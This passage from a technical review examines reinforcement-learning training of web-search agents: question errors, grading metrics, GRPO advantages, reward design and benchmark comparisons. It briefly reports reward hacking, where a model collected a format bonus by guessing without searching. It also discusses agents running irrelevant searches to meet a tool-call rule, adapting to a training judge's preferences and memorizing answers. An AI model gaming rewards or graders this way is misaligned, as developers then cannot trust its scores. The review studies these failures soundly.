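| Too easy, before rewriting | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| Too easy, after rewriting | 94% | 92% | 92% |
| Unsolved, before repair | 88% | 72% | 74% |
| Unsolved, after repair | 94% | 90% | 88% |

More than a quarter of the unsolved drafts had a second plausible answer, so an agent's failure often indicates a bad question. Repair helped a great deal, but one question in ten still had more than one answer. Making easy questions harder seems to have introduced a few faults, but the samples are so small that each question counts for two percentage points. The rewritten and repaired groups also exclude drafts the developers failed to fix, and annotators can easily miss a second answer to a question designed to be hard to search.

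Wang and colleagues also had people check 400 of the questions in *EvoBrowseComp*, and 87.8% passed every test. The annotators compared each question with the evidence its generator had collected, so they did not search the web for other answers.

All of these figures come from the teams that made the questions. Wan and colleagues provide an independent check of GenQAv4, a set of synthesized training questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 39% of the sample they used. But it also rejected 62% of their sample from three older, widely used question sets, so it may have been very strict. One of the rejected questions asks where in Thailand *The Beach* was filmed. The stored answer is the island of Koh Phi Phi, but the crew also filmed in Phuket, Bangkok and a national park.

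Handwritten questions have faults too. *BrowseComp-Plus (2025)*, which pairs BrowseComp questions with a fixed set of documents, describes a question about a book whose author later returned to acting, but the author and the actor were different people with the same name. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FineVerify*, split each question in a sample of 200 from that benchmark into separate conditions, checked proposed answers against every condition, and confirmed 10 errors. An error rate of 5% to 15% therefore seems plausible for carefully filtered synthesized questions, and the rate for unfiltered ones is probably much higher.

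### Comparing two answers

Once a question is in use, a grader has to compare the agent's answer with the stored one. Exact match can be written as

EM(ŷ, Y) = 1 if n(ŷ) = n(y) for some y ∈ Y, and 0 otherwise

where ŷ is the agent's answer, Y is the set of stored answers (often just one) and n is the normalization. Tao and colleagues train with this reward, plus a small bonus for a well-formed answer. But they compare answers only roughly when they check their questions, so a variant good enough to confirm the stored answer can still score zero in training.

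Token-level F1 gives credit for words in common. Wan and colleagues define it on sets of tokens, which here are roughly words and numbers. If G is the set in the agent's answer, T is the set in the stored answer and C = G ∩ T, then

P = |C| / |G|, R = |C| / |T|, F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of tokens in the agent's answer that also appear in the stored answer, and R is the share of tokens in the stored answer that also appear in the agent's answer. If the two answers have no tokens in common, F1 is 0.

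A judge model instead reads the question and both answers and returns a score J(q, ŷ, y), which is usually 1 if the answers mean the same thing and 0 if they don't.

Suppose the stored answer is "2 June 1943" and the agent gives "June 2, 1943". Exact match gives 0 because the order differs. F1 gives 1, as would a competent judge. If the agent instead gives "June 3, 1943", the date is wrong, but the answers share two of their three tokens, so precision and recall are both 2/3 and F1 is 0.67. Wan and colleagues collected this and other cases in which F1 disagreed with a judge. The exact-match scores below follow from the definition.

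| Question | Stored answer | Agent's answer | Exact match | F1 | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When was the composer born? | 2 June 1943 | June 3, 1943 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Whose side did Ares take? | the Trojan side | Trojans | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| What was the island's population in 2020? | 56000 | 56,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Which group classifies a certain physical model? | 2ℤ (the even integers) | ℤ₂ (the integers modulo 2) | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

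The score in the population example depends on how the code handles a comma. Wan and colleagues describe their normalization as removing punctuation, which would make "56,000" and "56000" identical. The score of 0 suggests that the program instead replaces the comma with a space, producing two tokens, "56" and "000".

F1 is arguably riskier than exact match as a reward because it gives partial credit to wrong answers. A date with the right month and year but the wrong day can earn two thirds of the reward. When Wan and colleagues replaced F1 with a cheap judge model, their agent improved substantially. The cheap judge agreed with a more expensive one on 97.62% of 1,176 answers. Wan and colleagues checked the 28 disagreements by hand and found that the cheap judge was wrong in 15 and the expensive one in 13.

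Chang and colleagues had more trouble with their judge, Qwen3-32B, which sometimes gave the same answer different scores. Its task was also more demanding, since it scored answers from 0 to 1 and gave partial credit for lists and descriptions, while Wan and colleagues needed only a yes or no. Judging seems reliable for names and numbers, and less so as answers get longer.

### Errors that better grading cannot fix

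Even a perfect comparison can't make up for a wrong stored answer. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards (2026)* separates wrong stored answers from faulty comparisons, which it describes as often fixable by ordinary engineering. An agent that answers "Phuket" to the question about *The Beach* scores 0 with all three graders, since even a judge that follows its instructions compares the answer with the stored one, Koh Phi Phi, and training then discourages a search that worked.

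Stored answers also go out of date. *REDSearcher (2026)*, which describes another training pipeline, makes questions harder by replacing a person's name with, for example, "the scholar with approximately N citations". Citation counts rise, so a year later the clue may fit someone else. An agent that trains on the live web can then find the current answer and get no reward because it doesn't match the stored one. A fixed collection of documents, as in *TRACE*, avoids this because the evidence never changes.

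A grader can also reward a lucky guess. Four of the five failed rollouts that Tao and colleagues print are for counting questions, with stored answers of 2, 2, 1 and 2. One question is how many of two sisters a certain sentence mentions. The answer must be 0, 1 or 2, so an agent that picks at random will be right a third of the time. Eight attempts without tools, as in Rufus-Air, would expose most questions like this, because at least one of eight random guesses among three options will be right about 96% of the time. Tao and colleagues do not list such a test among their checks.

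As a further safeguard, Chang and colleagues give an answer a positive reward only if the agent has made at least two successful tool calls. They also reduce the reward by up to half, depending on the share of tool calls that are badly formed, and give −0.1 to a rollout that uses up its budget without answering. They originally gave a small bonus for answers in the right format, but removed it after the model learned to collect it by guessing without searching.

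Under the two-call rule, an agent that guesses without searching gets no reward, but the rule doesn't ensure that the answer came from what the tools returned. An agent that remembers the answer can run two irrelevant searches and still get the full reward. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and look for such cases by inspecting rollouts instead of changing the reward.

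## How a right-or-wrong reward trains search

Reinforcement learning needs some rollouts that succeed, and a model with no practice at searching will rarely solve an obfuscated question. Most developers therefore train in two stages. They use supervised fine-tuning until the agent sometimes answers hard questions correctly, then use reinforcement learning to make it do so more often.

### Imitating rollouts that worked

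Liu and colleagues trained WebExplorer-8B this way, starting from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. A commercial model first attempted their synthesized questions using two tools. One returned the top ten Google results for each query, and the other opened a page and had a second model answer a specific question about it. Liu and colleagues threw out every rollout that ended in a wrong answer and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 13,000 examples.

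This filter checks only the final answer. If a rollout contains ten pointless searches and an eleventh that happens to work, the model learns to imitate all eleven.

Li and colleagues trained WebSailor-V2, an agent with 30 billion parameters, in much the same way. It scored 24.4% on BrowseComp after fine-tuning and 35.3% after reinforcement learning. They consider fine-tuning essential for fairly small models, because an agent that almost never reaches the right answer almost never gets a reward. Search-R1 was trained without it, but on much easier questions.

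For reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues needed only questions and answers. They used about 12,000 questions and sampled eight rollouts for each. A judge model, DeepSeek-V3, decided whether each answer was correct, and the reward was

R = 0.2 · R_format + R_correct

where R_format depends on whether the tool calls and reasoning follow the required format. At first the agent could use up to 50 turns and 64,000 tokens per rollout. As its searches grew longer, Liu and colleagues raised the limits in two steps to 100 turns and 128,000 tokens.

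### Comparing attempts at the same question

GRPO turns these rewards into a measure of how much better or worse each rollout did than the others on its question. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, give the standard formula. If G rollouts of one question earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

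where std is the standard deviation. Training makes the choices in a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at the question about Bobby Stokes's goal, and two of them give the correct answer, the 83rd minute. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

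The rarer a result is among the rollouts for a question, the further its advantage is from zero. If only one rollout in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. If seven are correct, they get +0.38 each and the one failure gets −2.65.

An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, typically as large as the agent, to predict how much reward the agent should expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. Jayadas and colleagues estimate that this saves roughly half the memory and computation.

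The model then changes so as to increase

J = E[ (1/G) Σ min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D_KL ]

where ρ_i is the probability of rollout i under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that produced it. The clip function keeps any single update small. Jayadas and colleagues set ε to 0.2, so once the updated model is 20% more likely to produce a good rollout, making it likelier still adds nothing to J. The last term penalizes the model for drifting too far from where it started.

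The calculation leaves out text from search results and web pages, since the agent didn't write it. Everything the agent wrote in a rollout gets the same advantage. In a successful attempt at the Stokes question, a query that found the 1976 final and a query that found nothing useful both get +1.73. In an attempt that found the right match but misread the minute, even the searches that worked get −0.58. Over thousands of questions, good queries should still be reinforced more than bad ones, because they appear more often in successful rollouts, but a single rollout doesn't show which steps mattered.

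When the reward has several parts, dividing by the standard deviation can also give a minor one a large influence on training. Suppose all eight answers are wrong, but six rollouts follow WebExplorer's format and earn 0.2, while two break it and earn 0. The mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation is 0.087, so the advantages are +0.58 and −1.73. Format has a fifth of the weight of correctness in the reward, but in this group it influences training as much as correctness did in the first example.

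Li and colleagues subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. The two correct rollouts in the Stokes example would then get +0.75 and the six wrong ones −0.25. This version gives less weight to questions the agent nearly always fails. The total size of the advantages in a group with one success in eight is 44% of the total in an evenly split group, compared with 66% under the standard formula.

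### When every attempt fails

If the eight answers are all wrong or all right, and there is no other reward, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the eight rollouts, even though each may have taken dozens of tool calls.

If the agent has a probability p of answering a question correctly and its G attempts are independent, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

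P(mixed) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Chance of success per attempt | Mixed groups, 8 attempts | Mixed groups, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 48% |
| 10% | 57% | 97% |
| 25% | 90% | over 99% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99% |
| 90% | 57% | 97% |
| 98% | 15% | 48% |

The fine-tuning stage makes more groups useful for training. If it raises the success rate on a question from 2% to 25%, a group of eight rollouts is six times as likely to contain both right and wrong answers. Larger groups are also more likely to contain both, but they require more rollouts. Li and colleagues used large groups and large batches instead of replacing groups that were all right or all wrong with newly sampled questions, because they considered resampling less efficient.

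The formula applies to one question at a time, so an average success rate over many questions can be misleading. An agent that always solves half of its questions and never solves the other half has a 50% success rate but never produces a mixed group. Developers therefore filter for difficulty question by question.

Even in a mixed group, some failures are poor training examples. Li and colleagues found that training on every failed rollout was unstable and that the agent could eventually stop following the required output format. They excluded some failures from the calculation, such as rollouts that reached the length limit without an answer. Chang and colleagues instead penalized such rollouts in the reward for Rufus-Air.

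A rollout can also fail through no fault of the agent. If a page doesn't load or a search service times out, a sensible search may end in a wrong answer, and training will then discourage that way of searching. Li and colleagues reduced this risk by storing results, retrying failed calls and switching to backup services. After trying many algorithms, they concluded that good data and reliable tools probably mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

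### Partial credit for a very small agent

A less strict reward can let a model learn from a group of wrong answers. Jayadas and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with Qwen3.5-0.8B. They trained it with GRPO on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require combining two to four facts, and let it search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Each group had five rollouts of up to ten turns and 8,192 tokens each. They did not fine-tune the model on another model's rollouts.

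They compared exact match, token-level F1, and F1 with a floor, which gives 0.1 to a well-formed rollout whose answer shares no words with the stored one.

The researchers trained three agents with each reward, using different random orderings of the questions, and kept everything else the same. They then tested all nine on 51,713 questions from seven collections, six of which the agents had not trained on. The untrained model scored 9.2% by exact match. The table gives each agent's best exact-match score in the first 180 training steps.

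| Reward in training | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with a floor | 32.2% | 29.2% | 30.8% | 30.7% |
| F1 | 31.3% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 30.5% |
| Exact match | 30.1% | 26.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% |

The model learned to search with all three rewards, but agents trained with exact match scored lowest in every run, even though the test also used exact match. They also scored lowest on F1 and on a looser test of whether the stored answer appeared anywhere in the agent's answer.

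The evidence for the ranking is fairly weak. If the rewards made no difference, exact match would still come last in all three runs one time in 27. Jayadas and colleagues also used the test questions to pick each agent's best checkpoint, which inflates the scores, and only the gap in the third run is clearly larger than that effect. The 180 steps cover little more than half of the training questions. When the third run continued to step 310, the exact-match agent recovered to 31.8%, ahead of the agent trained with a floor (30.9%) but behind the plain F1 agent (35.2%). Exact match may just be slower to start working. The study also covers only one model and one set of training questions.

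Jayadas and colleagues suspect that the cause is too few mixed groups. At the start of training, fewer than 5% of rollouts matched the stored answer exactly. If every question were equally hard, about 80% of the five-rollout groups would contain no exact match. The real share was probably higher because questions differ in difficulty. F1 can still rank five wrong answers if some share more words with the stored answer than others.

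But they didn't record how much the rewards varied within groups, so they couldn't test this explanation directly. Exact match did produce the smallest updates to the model in every run, which fits the explanation but could have other causes. A larger group might have solved the problem without partial credit.

The exact-match agents' main weakness was that they often failed to finish. On the multi-hop questions, 22.8% of their rollouts ended without an answer, compared with 12.7% for agents trained with F1 and 5.0% for those trained with F1 with a floor. Among finished rollouts with two searches, the exact-match agents were right most often, at 38.6%, though which rollouts finished differed by reward. Under exact match, a wrong answer earns no more than running out of space, so an agent that is usually wrong has little reason to stop searching and answer.

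Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) got a different result with larger models. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, they trained agents of 3 and 7 billion parameters with PPO. The 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 42.2% on seven question sets after training with exact match and 39.1% after training with F1. During training, the F1 agent had left more and more questions unanswered. Its score rose to 42.9% when they subtracted 0.1 from the reward if a rollout had no search and another 0.1 if it had no answer. The smaller agent scored 29.7% with exact match, 28.8% with F1 and 32.1% with F1 and the penalties.

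Xu and colleagues explain that an agent loses nothing by not answering, because a missing answer and a wrong one both earn zero. But that is also true of exact match, and F1 gives some reward for a nearly correct answer, so the explanation doesn't account for why only the F1 agents collapsed. The problem that Jayadas and colleagues suspect would not arise in the same form with PPO, which doesn't depend on mixed groups. In both studies, though, F1 agents answered more often when a wrong answer earned slightly more than no answer. Xu and colleagues' penalties also raised accuracy for both of their agents, while the floor made almost no difference to the average score of the 0.8-billion-parameter agents.

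Such rewards could encourage guessing, because an agent that earns 0.1 for any well-formed answer has no incentive to report that it couldn't find the answer.

### Longer searches

The change developers report most often is that their agents search for longer. During reinforcement learning, WebExplorer-8B went from about 11 tool calls per rollout to over 16, and its rollouts grew to more than 40,000 tokens, most of them from search results and pages. Its scores rose over the same period.

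| Benchmark | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 7.9% | 15.7% |
| BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese counterpart | 21.3% | 32.0% |
| GAIA | 43.7% | 50.0% |
| WebWalkerQA, facts in the subpages of websites | 59.8% | 62.7% |
| HLE | 16.0% | 17.3% |

During reinforcement learning, the score on BrowseComp doubled, while the score on HLE rose only from 16.0% to 17.3%. Liu and colleagues present the 17.3% as a sign that training on encyclopedic facts carries over to academic problems. It is a good score for a model of this size, but most of it must come from the original model or from imitating a stronger one.

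Liu and colleagues attribute the better BrowseComp scores to the longer searches, but they did not train a version with the number of calls held fixed. Although the two rose together, other skills that improved during training could also have raised the scores. Li and colleagues provide more direct evidence by limiting how much text WebSailor-V2 could accumulate before it had to answer. It scored about 16% on BrowseComp with a limit of 32,000 tokens and 35.3% with the full 128,000. It reached nearly 90% of its correct answers within 64,000 tokens, which implies a score of about 32% at that limit. Doubling the limit from 32,000 tokens therefore roughly doubled the score, and doubling it again added only three or four points.

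Right-or-wrong rewards don't always lengthen searches. In the longest run of the 0.8-billion-parameter study, the F1 agent's tool calls fell from 6.6 to 3.4 per question while its accuracy nearly quadrupled. Jayadas and colleagues think the 8,192-token limit caused this drop, since an agent that reached the limit scored zero and being brief made that less likely. WebExplorer-8B had a token limit about sixteen times as large and much harder questions, so longer searches helped.

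The training algorithm can also affect the number of searches without affecting accuracy. Xu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm. On three sets of single-fact questions, both agents answered 52.0% correctly, but the PPO agent searched 1.96 times per question and the REINFORCE agent 1.02 times.

### Which search skills the studies measure

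The number of tool calls measures persistence, or how long an agent keeps going before it answers. A good searcher also has to revise failed queries, check a promising candidate against the remaining clues, and combine evidence from different pages. The count doesn't distinguish an agent that does all of this in 16 calls from one that rewords the same hopeless query 16 times.

Li and colleagues illustrate query revision and checking with a 29-step rollout from BrowseComp. The task was to find a company that depended on a few large customers, settled a class action brought by a former employee, and announced that its founder would take a new role at the start of a fiscal third quarter. The agent first searched for the lawsuit and got results about McDonald's and FedEx. It then searched for the leadership change, using words likely to appear in the announcement, and found press releases about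 the founder of FormFactor, a maker of semiconductor test equipment. Before answering, it checked the company's place of incorporation, its customers and the lawsuit.

This example shows that the agent can revise queries and check candidates, but the developers chose it, and they don't report how often the agent did either before and after training. Obfuscated questions plausibly reward both habits, because many candidates fit one clue but few fit them all. Zeng and colleagues showed that extra checking improves accuracy, but they prompted existing models to check rather than training them to do it.

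There is also little evidence on combining facts. In the rollouts that Jayadas and colleagues read, the most common remaining problem was failing to identify the entity linking one step to the next, such as the referee in the Stokes question. None of the three rewards fixed this, and the researchers didn't count how often it happened.

Training may let an agent solve new questions, or only make it more reliable on those it could already solve sometimes. To find out which, Li and colleagues compared pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt, with pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds. On GAIA and another fairly easy benchmark, training raised pass@1 considerably but pass@3 only slightly, so they concluded that the agent had become more reliable. On BrowseComp, training raised both, which they took as a sign that the agent could now solve problems it couldn't before.

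The same pattern would appear if the agent had merely become more reliable everywhere, which is a simpler explanation. If its success rate on an easy question rises 30 points, from 50% to 80%, pass@3 rises only from 88% to 99%. On a hard question, a 10-point rise from 10% to 20% lifts pass@3 from 27% to 49%. Distinguishing the two explanations would take many more than three attempts per question, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that pass@3 may miss the upper limit of what the agent can do.

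### Separating retrieval from reasoning

On the live web, it is hard to tell why an agent failed. The search engine may not have returned the right page, or the agent may have read it and drawn the wrong conclusion. *BrowseComp-Plus* separates these possibilities by replacing the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents.

Its developers gave OpenAI's o3 model the questions and answers from BrowseComp and had it find pages that supported each clue. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the pages and looking for missing ones. They documented 830 of the 1,266 questions, with an average of 6.1 evidence documents each. To make the search realistic, the developers had another model break each question into about seven simpler ones and added pages that Google returned for them, which look relevant but mostly don't help.

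Because the documents never change, a researcher can swap one search tool for another, or skip the search and give the agent all the evidence. BM25, the keyword search in the table, matches words in the query with words in the documents. The alternative, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, is a neural network that matches by meaning.

| Model | Keyword search | Search by meaning | All evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
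| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | not reported |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 83.3% |
| Search-R1, 32 billion parameters | 3.9% | 10.4% | not reported |

Changing only the search tool raised GPT-5's score by 14 points and reduced its searches from 23.2 to 21.7 per question. Part of any BrowseComp score therefore depends on the search engine, so it is risky to compare agents whose developers used different search engines.

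Of the weaker models, GPT-4.1 leads Qwen3-32B by 25 points when both have to search, but by only 10 when both are given the evidence. Part of the remaining gap arises because the documents for 50 of the questions were too long for Qwen3-32B to take in. Qwen3-32B could reason from the evidence in most cases, but when it had to search, it averaged less than one search per question, despite instructions to use the search tool.

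These results suggest that BrowseComp is hard mostly because the evidence is hard to find, so it makes sense to train persistence. But how persistent an agent becomes depends on its training questions. Search-R1, which learned from questions that need one or two searches, made 1.7 searches per question here and did no better than Qwen3-32B.

More searching brings diminishing returns here as well. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B has three settings for reasoning effort. On the lowest, it ran 1.9 searches per question and got 13.4% right. On the middle setting, it ran 13.6 searches and got 29.9% right, and on the highest, it ran 23.9 and got 34.6% right. The higher settings also give the model more time to think, so the gains can't be attributed to the extra searches alone. The larger gpt-oss-120B got 42.9% right with only 18.4 searches.

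An agent can find a document and still fail to use it well. Claude Opus 4 retrieved 51% of the evidence documents and GPT-4.1 retrieved 37%, but they answered almost the same share of questions correctly (36.1% and 35.4%).

The test with all the evidence supplied also requires easier reasoning than real research does. Every document is relevant, the documents together are sufficient, and the question has one answer. The model has to connect facts, but it doesn't have to decide which sources deserve attention or whether it has read enough. *BrowseComp-Plus* tested finished models, so its results can't show how much reinforcement learning improved any of these skills.

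### BrowseComp scores in late 2026

Leading models now answer about nine in ten BrowseComp questions. In its September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports 91.5% for the new model, 90.4% for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, 90.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5. Several agents working together can do slightly better. R&D World (2026), citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% alone and 93.3% as a team of agents.

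Open models have come close. According to Steel.dev, a website that collects developers' reported results, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 91.2% and AREX-2, with only 27 billion parameters, scored 84.0%. AREX-2 could use up to 1,500 turns per question, compared with 100 for WebExplorer-8B. Claude Opus 5 had a budget of 10 million tokens, nearly eighty times WebExplorer-8B's limit. Longer searches probably explain part of the rise since 2025, but the base models, search tools and training data also changed, and these scores don't show how much each contributed.

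The best agents have little room left to improve their scores on BrowseComp. If the benchmark as a whole has the 5% error rate that Zhao and colleagues found in their sample, an agent that always found the true answer would score about 95%. *LiveBrowseComp* found that models have also memorized many of the answers.

Anthropic has begun to feature tests other than BrowseComp. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still had sections on single-agent and multi-agent BrowseComp. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 listed HLE and the benchmark DRACO under agentic search instead. For Anthropic's newest model, *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 82.1% on another search benchmark, WANDR, where Fable 5.1 scored 68.7%. That 13-point gap is far easier to interpret than the one or two points that now separate the leaders on BrowseComp.

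## Report scores of agents trained on short answers

Most report scores for agents trained on short answers come from other teams, who ran these agents to compare them with their own. Shao and colleagues made one of the broadest comparisons to evaluate DR Tulu, an 8-billion-parameter agent whose reinforcement learning used only requests for long answers.

### The DR Tulu comparison

Shao and colleagues gave each short-answer agent the official prompts of four report benchmarks and asked for full reports. They also tested Qwen3-8B, the model they built DR Tulu from, with no research training. They tested it once with ten results from a single search on the original question, and once running its own searches with DR Tulu's tools.

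| Agent | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASearcher, 7B | 26.9 | −13.0 | 19.4 | 7.8 | 10.3 |
| Search-R1, 7B | 22.2 | −0.1 | 27.9 | 9.5 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, own searches | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, one search | 40.4 | 16.5 | 56.1 | 33.3 | 36.5 |
| WebExplorer-8B | 42.5 | 33.7 | 64.8 | 36.7 | 44.4 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, 30B | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 | 50.0 |
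| DR Tulu, after fine-tuning | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 53.9 |
| DR Tulu, after reinforcement learning | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |

The averages are as published. The four scores for the fine-tuned DR Tulu average 54.5, which differs too little from the published average to change the ranking.

At face value, the table shows an advantage for report training. DR Tulu scores 15.6 points higher than Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch, the best short-answer agent in the table. DR Tulu also matches OpenAI's Deep Research, which averages 64.9. Two other short-answer agents, ASearcher and Search-R1, score below a model with no research training. Shao and colleagues conclude that training on short-answer questions does not carry over to realistic report tasks.

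But the scores of the four short-answer agents span almost 40 points, much more than the gap between the best of them and DR Tulu. All four trained on questions with short answers, so something else must account for most of that spread.

One likely reason for the low scores is that these agents write short answers. ScholarQA-CS2 measures an answer's relevance separately from how much of the required content it covers. ASearcher scores 94.0 for relevance and 13.7 for coverage, as one would expect from an agent that replies in a sentence or two. WebThinker, a 32-billion-parameter agent in the same study, averaged 28.9 on the four benchmarks in its default mode, where its answers had an average length of 92, presumably in words. In a report mode, which takes the model through a fixed writing procedure, the answers grew to about 4,400 and the average score rose to 50.2 with no further training.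 A low report score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an agent failed to find the material.

### Removing the citation scores

None of the short-answer agents gave citations, and ScholarQA-CS2 penalizes this heavily. The published totals match a plain average of four parts:

score = (coverage + relevance + citation precision + citation recall) / 4

Tongyi's average is (89.5 + 96.4 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 46.5, and the final DR Tulu's is (92.4 + 98.8 + 90.5 + 71.6) / 4 = 88.3. An agent without citations cannot score above 50. Ai2 ScholarQA, a fixed pipeline for literature reviews, scores 87.7 on this benchmark, nearly twice Tongyi's score, although Tongyi scores higher on both coverage and relevance.

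Leaving out ScholarQA-CS2 and averaging the other three benchmarks gives a different picture.

| Agent | Four benchmarks | Without ScholarQA-CS2 |
|---|---|---|
| ASearcher | 10.3 | 4.7 |
| Search-R1 | 14.9 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, own searches | 31.9 | 23.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, one search | 36.5 | 35.3 |
| WebExplorer-8B | 44.4 | 45.1 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| DR Tulu, after fine-tuning | 53.9 | 48.5 |
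| DR Tulu, after reinforcement learning | 65.6 | 58.0 |

DR Tulu's final lead over Tongyi shrinks from 15.6 points to 6.8. Keeping ScholarQA-CS2 but dropping its two citation parts leaves a similar lead of 5.8 points. More than half of the original lead therefore came from citations.

Tongyi also moves ahead of the fine-tuned DR Tulu, though this depends on its 8.1-point lead on HealthBench. On the other two benchmarks, the agents score within two points of each other, and each leads on one.

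The original average is a fair measure of the finished report, since citations matter to anyone who wants to check it. But it doesn't measure well how an agent searches and combines what it finds, because an agent can do both well and still omit citations.

The remaining gap is mostly in analysis, judging by the separate grades on DeepResearch Bench. Tongyi scores 34.3 for insight, against 44.5 for the final DR Tulu. The gap is about half as large for comprehensiveness (39.1 against 44.2) and smaller still for following instructions (46.8 against 49.4). Tongyi's reports are slightly more readable (45.4 against 42.4). DR Tulu scored 35.3 for insight before reinforcement learning, so nearly all of its advantage there appeared during that last stage.

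### Other differences between the agents

The agents also differ in size and tools. Tongyi has 30.5 billion parameters and uses 3.3 billion of them for each token, while DR Tulu has 8 billion and uses them all. DR Tulu has a tool that searches scientific papers and returns the relevant paragraphs, and it used this tool for 90% of its searches on ScholarQA-CS2. WebExplorer has only web search and a page reader. Shao and colleagues ran Tongyi and WebExplorer with their default settings but replaced the model that summarizes web pages with Qwen3-8B. This may have put both agents at a disadvantage.

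The graders could also favor DR Tulu. GPT-4.1-mini scored DR Tulu's reports during reinforcement learning, and it also grades ResearchQA, where DR Tulu leads Tongyi by 9.0 points. The lead is 6.6 points on HealthBench, which the larger GPT-4.1 grades, and 4.8 on DeepResearch Bench, which Google's Gemini models grade. The lead is largest where the grader is the training judge. Three benchmarks are too few to establish a pattern, but Shao and colleagues suspect that DR Tulu learned some of its training judge's preferences.

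Chance probably explains little of the gap. Shao and colleagues reran the final DR Tulu with its original browsing tool as part of a comparison of browsing tools. Its HealthBench score rose from 52.8 to 54.0, and its four-benchmark average changed by only 0.1.

Tongyi also searched more than DR Tulu, making 23.0 tool calls per question on ScholarQA-CS2 compared with 4.3. The habit of searching many times that it developed on obscure questions evidently carries over to writing reports. It is less clear whether the extra searches help, since DR Tulu covered slightly more of the required content.

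### QUEST against Tongyi at the same size

Xie and colleagues removed the difference in model size by applying their training recipe, which uses rubrics for both factual tasks and reports, to Qwen3-30B-A3B. Tongyi's developers had started from the base version of the same model.

| Benchmark | Tongyi DeepResearch | QUEST-30B |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 43.4 | 37.0 |
| HLE | 32.9 | 24.6 |
| GAIA | 70.9 | 69.0 |
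| BrowseComp-Plus | 44.5 | 48.2 |
| WideSearch | 37.3 | 54.2 |
| Mind2Web 2 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 40.5 | 45.3 |
| LiveResearchBench | 56.3 | 74.1 |

Tongyi leads on three benchmarks that require one short answer. QUEST-30B leads on both report benchmarks. It also leads on WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts, and on Mind2Web 2, which requires meeting explicit conditions and citing sources. Xie and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent's strengths reflect its training data.

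The pattern fits that explanation, but the sizes of the gaps are less reliable. Tongyi's scores on BrowseComp, HLE and GAIA come from its own developers. Xie and colleagues ran Tongyi themselves on WideSearch, Mind2Web 2 and LiveResearchBench, and an agent rarely scores as well when another team runs it as when its developers do. The gaps on those three benchmarks range from 12 to 18 points. On DeepResearch Bench, where Xie and colleagues used an existing score for Tongyi, the gap is 4.8 points.

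QUEST-35B, a newer agent from the same team, beats QUEST-30B on the other seven benchmarks but scores 5.9 points lower on LiveResearchBench. OpenResearcher, another open agent of about the same size, beats Tongyi by 5.0 points on LiveResearchBench but trails it by 5.1 on DeepResearch Bench, so the two report benchmarks apparently measure different things.

QUEST uses a separate model, GPT-5-mini, to summarize web pages and to condense its notes when a search runs long. This should be particularly useful on WideSearch.

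Xie and colleagues used Tongyi to produce the example rollouts for fine-tuning QUEST-30B, then had GPT-5.2 polish the reports and GPT-5-mini insert citations. They kept only rollouts that scored well. QUEST-30B therefore learned to imitate the searches of an agent trained mainly on short answers. This suggests that Tongyi could already find much of the material for a good report and was weaker at writing and citing. The selection of good rollouts and the later reinforcement learning could also have improved QUEST-30B's searches, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the writing.

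Mind2Web 2 checks answers against the pages they cite, so Tongyi must have named sources in at least some of its answers to score on it. Its citation scores of zero on ScholarQA-CS2 in the DR Tulu comparison may therefore be due to the prompt or the expected format rather than an inability to cite.

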